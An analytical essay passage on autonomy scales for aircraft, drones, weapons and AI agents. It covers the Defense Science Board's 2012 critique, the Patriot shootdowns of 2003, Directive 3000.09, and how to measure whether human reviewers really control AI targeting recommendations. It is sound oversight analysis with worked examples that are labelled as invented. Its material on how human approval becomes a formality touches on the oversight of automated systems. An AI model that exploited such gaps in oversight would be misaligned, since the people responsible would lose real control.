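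Kaliardos accepts that such a summary may be good enough to describe cars. The FAA does not use levels when it approves the design of a crewed aircraft, because they would hide details that its specialists need. The specialists may examine hundreds of functions, including how each one works and which assumptions about the pilot it is based on.

### New scales keep appearing

Aviation groups have nevertheless proposed new levels for air taxis and drones. Kaliardos describes an FAA scheme for air taxis with three categories, in which the human is “within”, “on” or “over” the loop. He could not find a clear boundary between “on”, where a person supervises and can take over, and “over”, where the automation tells the person when to act. Many current airliners seem to fit both. An advisory committee on drones then appeared to recommend basing pilots' qualifications and equipment requirements on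 similar levels. Kaliardos warned against using levels to set safety requirements, because the right requirement depends on how people and automation share each function.

Researchers are also making scales for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks somewhat independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, and suggest certificates that would state an agent's level. But they offer only early ideas for evaluating autonomy, and do not test whether raters would agree on an agent's level or whether the level predicts how well users catch its mistakes. Finished agents may be much harder to classify than the developers' statements in *You Shall Not Pass!* were. For example,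 a coding agent that asks before installing software but deletes files without asking would make its user an approver for one action and an observer for the other.

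## Why did US defense advisers reject military autonomy levels?

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended abandoning autonomy scales, but new ones for drones and AI agents have kept appearing. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its main objection was to using levels as a plan for developing and buying uncrewed vehicles. By then the armed forces had several scales, and they did not all rank the same thing.

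### What three military scales rank

Many military scales descend from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, according to Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017), a study from CNA, which does research for the US Navy. The study miscopies the levels, giving levels 6 and 7 identical wording and omitting the level at which the computer acts first and always reports afterward.

In 2002, a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory set out to measure the autonomy of uncrewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory's control levels run from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, full autonomy. An aircraft moves up the scale by handling its own faults, then coordinating with other aircraft, then assessing more of the battle around it. The levels rank capability, so an aircraft's level does not show whether anyone has allowed it to use its abilities.

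The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, led a broader effort called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). According to NIST, participants at the first meeting discussed the Air Force laboratory's levels and another set from the Army Science Board. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) lists contributors from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Boeing.

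ALFUS has three axes: mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and the machine's independence from people. According to NIST, a machine at the top level has to make the most detailed map its mission needs, adapt to extreme terrain and climate, and operate without a communications link to its operator. ALFUS therefore ranks machines by a mixture of capability and independence.

Its users can also reduce the three scores to a single value, which defeats much of the axes' purpose. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 10 and a user averages the scores. A robot that sweeps an empty hangar without help could then get the same average, 5, as one that an operator steers through a burning building. The first might score 9 for independence and 3 on each of the other axes, while the second might score 1 for independence and 7 on each of the others.

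A third scheme comes closest to ranking permission. It has only three ranks, which Ilachinski describes by the operator's role. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on until the person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it or can stop it.

A three-level scale is easier to remember than a ten-level one, but it isn't always easier to apply. Ilachinski, for example, classifies Israel's Harpy, a munition that searches an area for enemy radars and dives into them, as having a human on the loop, and a few pages later as having a human out of the loop.

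| Scale | What moves a system up | What it mainly ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory control levels | Handling faults, working with other aircraft, understanding the battle | Capability |
| ALFUS | Harder missions, harder environments, less human help | Capability and independence |
| In, on or out of the loop | The operator approves, then only supervises, then does neither | Permission |

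An aircraft that can coordinate a whole formation but needs approval for every turn would be high on the Air Force scale and at the bottom of the last one. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* draws a similar distinction between the machine's complexity and its relationship with the person in command. It adds a third dimension, the type of decision, and recommends giving up the search for one set of levels that covers all three. None of the three scales covers the type of decision in much detail, though choosing a route is very different from choosing a target.

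### What the advisers objected to

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the twelve-member task force that wrote the 2012 report. Other members included computer scientists, retired generals, a retired admiral, and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. David Woods was also a member. He and Sidney Dekker had criticized function allocation ten years earlier, so the report does not independently confirm their critique.

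In 2010 the Pentagon asked the task force to look for more aggressive uses of autonomy. The task force concluded that the armed forces were neglecting proven functions such as automatic takeoff and landing, and it thought autonomy levels were one of the obstacles to wider use.

One of the task force's complaints was that the services, and even groups within a single service, were wasting a lot of time and money on competing definitions. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a survey of plans across the US military and other agencies, also found that working groups had debated definitions and levels for several years. It described the task force's report as an attempt to end these repeated debates.

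The task force's more serious complaint was that planners had misunderstood the purpose of levels. It said Sheridan had provided terms for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment in a mission, but planners had turned the levels into milestones on a roadmap. They had assumed that a machine takes over a complete task, that a vehicle stays at one level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below.

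The last assumption is false of the 1978 scale. Engineers might move an aircraft from level 5 to level 6 by changing a few lines of code so that the operator's silence counts as consent, but getting from level 1 to level 2, where the computer must work out feasible routes, could take years. This objection applies less to the Air Force laboratory's levels, because the laboratory designed them as a sequence of increasing abilities.

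Both scales rest on the false assumption that a vehicle stays at one level. A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and the way people and computers share each one can change from minute to minute. A vehicle can therefore be at several levels at once, like Miller's e-mail filter. A supporter of levels could answer that each function should have its own level, much as SAE International applies its driving levels to whichever feature is in use. That would meet the objection, but it would also end the practice of setting one target level for a whole vehicle.

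The task force also argued that this practice produces bad designs. A program manager who has to reach the next level will pay for a new function on board the vehicle, but has less reason to pay for the display that would let an operator check whether the function is serving the mission. According to the task force, the resulting system is brittle, meaning it works well in expected conditions but breaks down outside them. The armed forces then need extra people to fill the gaps, and commanders find the vehicle hard to adapt to a new mission.

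The task force's final objection was that a scale ending in full autonomy can make every improvement look like a step toward a machine that nobody controls. It thought this fear discouraged commanders from using the technology, and it told them that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a soldier who has lost radio contact can still open fire, and limits set in advance do not let a commander correct a decision as it happens.

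The task force rejected discrete levels but still described autonomy as a continuum, from people making every decision to people giving only high-level supervision. A continuum has no arbitrary steps, but it still has only one dimension, and ranking vehicles along it would have most of the same problems.

### The replacement: three views of a design

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to replace autonomy levels with a framework that requires designers to state who does what, when, and with what trade-offs. Its task force offered a version as a starting point. Designers would examine a system from three views, and officials would check all three when they set requirements and reviewed the design.

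The first view divides the work by echelon of command. A pilot or sensor operator manages the vehicle's movement, sensors and communications. A team leader plans and revises the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander works out what is happening across the whole area and prepares for contingencies. Murphy and Shields (2012) emphasized in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* that people, computers or a mix of both can perform each function, and that moving a function from a person to a computer changes the system's performance, its cost and the number of people it needs.

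The second view covers the mission from start to finish. Before takeoff, software might help plan the route and record which decisions it may make on its own. During the mission, it might check for signs that the plan is out of date. At the end, it might land the aircraft and sort the data.

The third view consists of five trade-offs, which every design makes whether or not anyone notices:

| Trade-off | What the designer has to balance | What can go wrong |
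|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against the ability to adapt | The system breaks down when something surprises it |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking that it still fits | The system keeps following the wrong plan |
| Impact | Concentrating action in one unit against spreading it across several | Coordination takes too many people |
| Perspectives | A close view against a wide one | People get too much data and decide slowly |
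| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

The report defines the five trade-offs in a list before explaining each one, and the list appears to swap the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives".

Woods clearly influenced the framework's emphasis on surprises and coordination, and the bibliography includes two papers on coactive design by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues. But the task force also asked designers to allocate cognitive functions explicitly between people and computers, which Dekker and Woods had criticized. It partly avoided their objection by letting allocations change during a mission and by asking about side effects.

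### One drone mission

An invented mission shows how the framework differs from a level. An uncrewed aircraft spends 20 hours watching a mountain road for trucks that may be carrying weapons. A pilot and a sensor operator run the aircraft, a team leader directs it and two other aircraft, and a commander is responsible for the region. The number after each entry is its approximate level on the 1978 scale.

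| | Preparing and taking off | Watching the road | Returning and landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and sensor operator | Software takes off unless the pilot stops it (6) | Software marks possible trucks, and the sensor operator picks one to follow (2) | Software lands the aircraft and reports that it has done so (7) |
| Team leader | Software plans a route and flies it if the leader approves (5) | If an aircraft breaks down, software lists ways to cover the gap and recommends one (3) | Software selects a replacement aircraft, and the leader decides whether to use it (4) |
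| Commander | The commander works out which roads to watch and enters them (1) | Software lists other roads worth watching, and the commander picks one (2) | Software sorts the recordings and reports what it set aside (7) |

A buyer who wanted a single level for this system could justify choosing 7, because it is the highest, or 4, because it is in the middle. No single level is the most common, since 2 and 7 each appear twice. An engineer could not work out what to build from any of these numbers.

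If the aircraft loses its radio link while watching the road, many designers would have it fly home automatically, which the task force counted among the proven functions. But the trade-offs raise questions about that rule. Flying home works well if the radio is broken, but if an enemy is jamming the link, the rule lets the enemy clear the road of aircraft whenever the trucks need to pass (fitness). The rule also puts the aircraft's safety ahead of the mission (responsibility). And a storm may have closed the planned route home (plans).

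Another design might let the aircraft stay for an hour and record what it sees, within limits the commander set before takeoff. Under both designs, the aircraft acts without consulting anyone once the link is gone, so the 1978 scale gives no reason to distinguish them. The framework shows how they differ and who should have made the choice.

It does not say which design is better. Suppose staying brings a gain *G* if the enemy is jamming the link and does harm *C* if the radio is broken, and that jamming causes a fraction *q* of lost links. Staying is better on average if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. If jamming causes one lost link in five, the gain has to be more than four times the harm. Someone has to estimate all three quantities from tests, intelligence and past missions.

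The framework is generally weak as a procurement tool because it lacks ways to measure trade-offs. The task force admitted that balancing performance against resilience would require a formal measure of brittleness, and Murphy and Shields called for new ways to quantify trade-offs and the effort of coordination. Without such measures, two competent officials could fill in the same tables and still disagree about which of two aircraft to buy. The framework may help officials ask better questions, but nobody had shown that it would make their decisions more consistent.

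### Experience more than experiments

The task force relied mainly on what its members knew and what people told them. The report lists 24 briefings, mostly from the armed forces, Pentagon offices and research agencies, with six from defense companies. The section that rejects levels cites one work, a 1992 book by Sheridan. It doesn't draw on any experiment that compared levels, although researchers had by then tested several levels with people supervising uncrewed aircraft.

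Some of its claims do not need an experiment. One good example is enough to show that a vehicle can be at several levels at once, and experienced officials are well placed to report that their colleagues spend too long arguing about definitions. But the claim that levels lead to brittle designs does need an experiment, because it is about cause and effect.

The best evidence in the report comes from the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the US used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. Extra data from the Predator increased the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Automatic takeoff and landing could have cut the aircraft's operating costs by 30%. The passage cites no source for these figures.

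Staffing had become a problem across the drone fleet. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for one patrol to need 170 people. At that rate, 85 patrols would take

85 × 170 = 14,450 people,

compared with 3,400 for the original 20. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a similar figure of some 200 people for each continuous patrol.

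These numbers show that adding automation to a vehicle need not reduce the number of people it requires. They support the advice to look beyond the vehicle, but they do not show that levels were to blame. The Predator entered production in 1997, according to Ilachinski, five years before the Air Force laboratory's team wrote about its metrics. The task force gave other reasons for the trouble, mainly that the Pentagon had rushed uncrewed systems into two wars before anyone had worked out how to staff and use them. Its report also does not compare programs that used levels with similar programs that did not, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of levels.

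Its advice on levels is therefore best read as informed judgment. It deserves weight because the members included people who had built, bought and commanded such systems, and because it matches the airlines' experience with rigid levels in the cockpit. However, several members worked for companies that stood to gain if the Pentagon used more autonomy.

### What happened to the advice

Parts of the Pentagon adopted the new language quickly. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry on the military's autonomy research, began with the task force's three views. It divided the research into four areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of machines, and testing. It did not set a series of levels for programs to advance through.

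Yet Bornstein also wanted people and machines to "adjust the level of authority" as the situation and their relative performance changed. This use of "level" is compatible with the 2012 advice because it describes a moment in the mission rather than the vehicle. It also suggests why the idea of levels is hard to give up, since anyone who wants to vary a machine's freedom over time needs a way to say how much it has.

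The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), under different chairs. The study treated autonomy as the result of delegating a decision within specific boundaries. It sorted technologies by whether they help a machine sense, think, act or work in a team, and by whether they were already available, likely soon or possible in the long term. This gave planners a way to track progress without levels. The study also repeated the point that no machine or person is truly autonomous, citing an article Woods co-wrote with Bradshaw.

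But the board itself continued to disagree over definitions, which seem hard to do without even for people who think the search for one is a waste of money. In 2012 the task force counted any capability delegated to a machine as autonomous. The 2016 study classed systems that follow fixed rules without deviation as automated, not autonomous. An autopilot that flies from one preset point to the next is autonomous under the first definition but not the second.

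Five years after the 2012 report advised abandoning levels, its proposed replacement was still unfinished. In 2017 Ilachinski agreed that scales were of limited practical use because they leave out the circumstances in which a machine works, but he found that nobody had yet produced a usable framework to replace them. He also described the development of ALFUS, the most elaborate military scale, as stalled, and recommended drawing on its lessons while developing the "skeleton" from the 2012 report. These documents do not show what program offices do today.

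Categories based on the operator's role lasted better. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued four months after the 2012 report and revised in 2023, still distinguishes weapons partly by what the operator can do. A rule has to specify which weapons it covers, and a list of trade-offs would do that poorly.

People who build autonomy scales usually defend them as a common language. Huang, Albus and colleagues argued that evaluating a machine's autonomy requires standard definitions that can support measurements. NIST also noted that other standards for uncrewed systems had adopted or referred to the ALFUS definitions, and took this as proof that the definitions were reducing confusion. Adoption is reasonable evidence that engineers find the definitions useful, but not that two engineers would give the same robot the same level or that the level would help them choose between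 designs.

The drone industry was still looking for that common language in 2024. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them from the drone company Exyn Technologies, acknowledged offering "yet another level definition" and hoped the industry would agree on it. They said one of their biggest difficulties was defining the environment in which a drone could fly. ALFUS had made environment one of its three axes two decades earlier.

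## Does an autonomy level show how much authority a military system holds?

To judge how much authority a weapon has, an official needs to know at least what it may do without someone's approval and how far people actually decide what happens. Autonomy scales often also include what the machine is able to do, which is a separate question.

| | Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
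| Capability | What can the machine do without help? | Tests |
| Permission | What may it do before a person approves? | Orders, rules of engagement, software settings |
| Practical control | How far do people decide the outcome? | What operators saw, knew, had time for and did |

What a military system is permitted to do can change while its capabilities stay the same. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the Pentagon should be allowed to use the models for, and the dispute would have been much the same if the models had been more or less capable.

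Practical control can change while the other two stay the same. Most of the 1978 scale describes permission, and does so fairly well. But a level that requires a person's approval doesn't show whether that person could refuse in practice.

### Ten minutes or one

Suppose an army has two systems that search drone video and recommend trucks to strike. Neither can launch a strike until a person approves it, so both are at level 5 on the 1978 scale. Each has two reviewers, who split the recommendations between them. With *m* reviewers and *r* recommendations an hour, the average time for each recommendation is

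60*m* / *r* minutes.

One system makes 12 recommendations an hour, which leaves ten minutes for each, enough time for a reviewer to replay the video, check a list of protected sites and ask whether another unit has people nearby. The other makes 120 an hour, which leaves one minute for each, enough to look at a still image and the software's confidence score.

The effect on mistakes could be large. Suppose 5% of each system's recommendations are wrong, a proper check takes six minutes and catches 90% of the wrong ones, and a one-minute look catches 30%.

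| | 12 an hour | 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each recommendation | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 0.6 | 6 |
| Share the reviewers catch | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong strikes approved per hour | 0.06 | 4.2 |

The slower system's reviewers approve a wrong strike about once every 17 hours. The faster system's reviewers approve about four every hour, or 70 times as many, because they review ten times as many strikes and, checking in a hurry, wrongly approve seven times as large a share of them.

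If the reviewers of the faster system kept to the six-minute check, they would get through 20 recommendations an hour, leave the other 100 unread, and approve a wrong strike about once every ten hours. The level does matter here, because when a system needs approval, an unread recommendation leads to no strike. At level 6, where the machine acts unless someone stops it, all 100 would go ahead.

That protection lasts only as long as commanders will accept 20 decisions an hour from a system that offers 120. If they press for more, approval becomes a formality, even though the system stays at level 5.

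Extra time does not guarantee a real check either. Most of the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. A person with ten minutes can make an independent judgment, but someone still has to find out whether they do.

### A planner that only advises

Suppose the same army has planning software that recommends where to send its drones. The region has 40 areas, and the army has enough drones to watch eight. Each morning the software lists the ten areas it rates most important, and the commander picks eight. The commander may ignore the list, so the software is at about level 3, two levels below the systems that recommend strikes.

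There are about 77 million ways to choose eight areas from 40, but only 45 ways to choose eight from the software's list of ten. A commander who works from the list therefore makes a small choice after the software has made a much larger one. A commander who knows the region well might notice a bad omission and add an area by hand, but this becomes less likely after a year of good lists, with fewer staff officers studying the other 30 areas.

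The planner also affects decisions made by people who never see it. Suppose it leaves out the valley where an aid agency loads its trucks, so nobody watches the loading. The trucks later enter an area that a drone is watching, and the software recommends a strike. A reviewer with a full ten minutes could approve it in good faith, because there is no video of sacks of flour being loaded onto the trucks.

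Similar planning software is already in use. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. He said planners now ask software what to attack, with what, and how. In conventional planning, many specialists work on those questions and check one another. Relying on a single recommendation from software can remove that safeguard, even when people keep the right to decide.

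### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The figures above are invented, but the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a real case where formal permission and practical control differed. During the invasion of Iraq, it destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also reports that another US fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the fighter.

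*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the fullest account of the human side of the Patriot missile system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant. Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

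One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is crowded and a radar track is much easier to misidentify. Early studies found the logic too brittle for ordinary aircraft, so when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

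In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley says the Army became complacent after the war and relied on the automatic mode more than it should have. He warned against this in 1992, without success.

In March 2003, a Patriot misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the crew as firing in self-defense on the system's recommendation, which sounds like semi-automatic mode, but Hawley's account implies that units were using automatic mode at the time. Semi-automatic mode may have given the crew little more practical control than automatic mode, because a crew that believes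 a missile is coming at its own radar has very little time and a strong reason to accept the system's recommendation.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. Then interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed the F-18.

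The standby rule moved Patriot from level 6 to level 5 on paper, because a person now had to act before it could fire. But the order that gave consent sounded like an order to prepare. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Someone who consents without knowing it has less control than someone who can veto and knows that the time to do so is limited.

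An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of Patriot's engagements had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened. This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, although the briefing attributes it to the Army's choice of training rather than to automation itself.

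The two friendly aircraft that Patriot hit were among only 11 targets it engaged, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The other nine appear to have been Iraqi missiles. The 18% does not measure how often Patriot misjudged a friendly aircraft, because it leaves out every aircraft that Patriot tracked and did not fire on.

### Three explanations for the shootdowns

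The official review came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, the same advisory body whose 2012 report rejected autonomy levels. The full review is classified, but the board released a summary in 2005. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It still judged Patriot a substantial success overall.

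Hawley put more weight on the people and the organization. In his view, the Army trusted the system naively, did not prepare crews to oversee it, and failed to see that supervising an automated engagement is a different job from running one by hand. He also criticized the design because automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the system.

Ding (2024) looked further back, to how the software was developed. He compared the Patriot case with three other military accidents and failures involving software, and attributed Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote the code. He argued that a better culture and structure in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction.

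These explanations are partly compatible, since contractors who had listened more closely to crews might have built the control points that Hawley found lacking. But they point to different remedies. The "too much autonomy" explanation suggests choosing a lower level, but semi-automatic mode is too slow for ballistic missiles, and the F-18 was shot down after commanders had already put a person back into the sequence. A better remedy for that accident would have been to keep the same autonomy level and give headquarters a clear warning that making a launcher ready would fire it.

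### What Directive 3000.09 asks

The Pentagon's rules for such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons by what an operator has to do once the weapon is active:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Can select and engage targets without further action by an operator |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |
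| Semi-autonomous | Intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |

A specific group means something like a particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. An operator who tells a weapon to destroy any tank of that model has therefore not selected its targets.

Operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, so the categories do not form a scale. Readers easily miss this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the definitions to "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop", and contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate the categories, and recommends that the Pentagon tighten the definitions without starting again.

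The category affects who has to approve a weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Some supervised weapons are also exempt, including those that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt when used against missiles. The exemptions therefore depend on the weapon's job and its targets as well as the operator's role, and no single autonomy level records all three.

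Both invented strike systems count as semi-autonomous, whether a reviewer has ten minutes or one minute. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to find, track, identify and prioritize targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select them, but it does not specify how long that decision should take.

It does require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Despite the word "levels", this is not a scale, because it has no ranks and does not say that more judgment is always better. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that no fixed level suits every context, since what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment can include earlier decisions about when, where and why to use a weapon,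 so it is not the same as manual control.

This flexibility is reasonable. A commander who lets a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles for the next hour, in empty sea, has probably exercised more judgment than a reviewer who approves 60 strikes in that hour. But the flexibility also makes the standard hard to fail. Two officials could disagree about whether one minute is appropriate for the system that makes 120 recommendations an hour, and nothing in the phrase would settle it.

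Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The tactical director in the F-18 case lacked that information. The directive also counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a failure, so nobody could excuse such an accident by saying the software ran as programmed.

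### An overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, no new version appears to have been published, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. Federal law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days.

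Some of the argument over the revision is about speed. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

People also disagree about what the rules should cover. The rules currently exclude systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out the invented planner. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the decisive choices have moved from the drone to the software that directs it. They would count any software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The planner engages nothing, so that definition would still exclude it, but they also want the rules to cover any software whose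 actions can lead to a kill.

The House Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the draft would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. This would cover the planner. It might also cover an AI weather forecast that a squadron uses to time an attack, so officials would need to tell a major influence from a trivial one. They could not use an autonomy level to do this, because the planner's level is low despite its influence.

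### What a level is still good for

Levels can still help the people who oversee weapons, because they give engineers, lawyers and commanders some shared terms. Ilachinski called the lack of a common language a major obstacle to developing autonomous weapons. All three groups can understand a short statement such as "The operator has to approve each target", and an engineer can check it against the software.

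A coarse category also works as a screen for choosing which weapons get senior review, since the Pentagon cannot send every guided missile to three senior officials. Sorting weapons by the operator's role takes little effort, and officials can do it from a design document before the weapon is built. The screen needs its exemptions because supervised autonomous defenses are common. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had them. The screen will also let through some troubling cases, such as the system that leaves its reviewers one minute. That is acceptable as long as nobody treats passing the screen as proof of human control.

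A third point in favor of levels is that one line on the scale may matter more than the rest. Limited laboratory evidence suggests that people cope worse with failures once a machine moves from analyzing a situation to selecting an action. If that holds for weapons, officials would have good reason to look harder at any system past that line, including those that recommend strikes, since they already help select an action. But the directive draws its line later. It treats these systems as semi-autonomous because a person makes the final choice, and the current rules exempt most of them from senior review.

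A regulator who knew only whether an operator's silence counts as consent would also know something important about a weapon.

### What a fuller assessment would record

Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous means little until someone names the function. A land mine and a toaster both work with no human in the loop, and both use simple switches, but the mine kills people. A useful record would therefore start with the function and then cover the other things that gave people more or less control in the cases above. For the three invented systems, it might look like this:

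| What to record | Strikes, 12 an hour | Strikes, 120 an hour | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Recommends trucks to strike | Recommends trucks to strike | Recommends areas to watch |
| Scope | One area, one kind of target | One area, one kind of target | The whole region, every day |
| If nobody acts | No strike | No strike | Yesterday's plan continues |
| Time to intervene | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 2 hours |
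| Independent information | Raw video, other units | Usually a still image | Staff reports, if anyone still writes them |
| Reversibility | None after impact | None after impact | Aircraft can move, but missed events are lost |
| Observed override rate | 4.5% | 1.5% | No changes in 60 days |
| Planted errors caught | 90% | 30% | Not tested |

The entries for the two strike systems first differ in the row for time. The planner has the lowest autonomy level and gives its user the most time, but nobody has changed its list in two months. That may be because the planner is excellent, or because the commander has stopped reading past the top of the page.

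An override rate cannot settle which, because it mixes the machine's accuracy with the reviewers' care. If reviewers never reject a good recommendation, then

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers catch.

If the faster strike system's software is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, they reject 1.5% of its recommendations. Careful reviewers who catch 90% of errors would also reject about 1.5% if the software were wrong only 1.7% of the time. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, an army can plant recommendations it knows are wrong in exercises and count how many the reviewers reject.

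Busy systems would produce enough data quickly. About 500 recommendations from each system would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between override rates of 4.5% and 1.5%. The slower system would make that many in around 42 hours, and the faster one in about four. A couple of dozen planted errors would be plenty to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 30%. Patriot engaged only 11 targets in the whole invasion, so nearly all the evidence for weapons like it would have to come from simulators.

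The record would also go out of date. Ilachinski points out that nobody can permanently certify a system that learns from experience, and crews change as well. The Defense Science Board (2016) wanted people to be able to tell whether a deployed system was still working within its competence, and to act if it was not. The 2026 White House memorandum calls a similar idea controllability and defines it as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Both ideas come closer to practical control than a level does, and both need measurements like those in the last rows of the table.

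Nobody has shown that officials would make better decisions with a record like this. The record shares some weaknesses with the framework the board proposed in 2012. Two assessors might describe a system's scope differently, and there is no formula for weighing a short time to intervene against a narrow set of targets. Officials could use it to rank few pairs of systems, though an official deciding whether to field one weapon may not need a ranking. Reviewers could also game it. If commanders demanded an override rate of 5%, tired reviewers could meet the target by rejecting every twentieth recommendation.

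Its advantage is that several entries are counts, which an outsider can check and which can be embarrassing. The counts don't establish how much control is enough. The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army, asks what standard a commander has to meet when AI has written the recommendation and the whole process takes less than 90 seconds. It finds no answer in published Australian doctrine. An army can measure how long the process takes, but someone of sufficient rank has to decide whether that time is acceptable.
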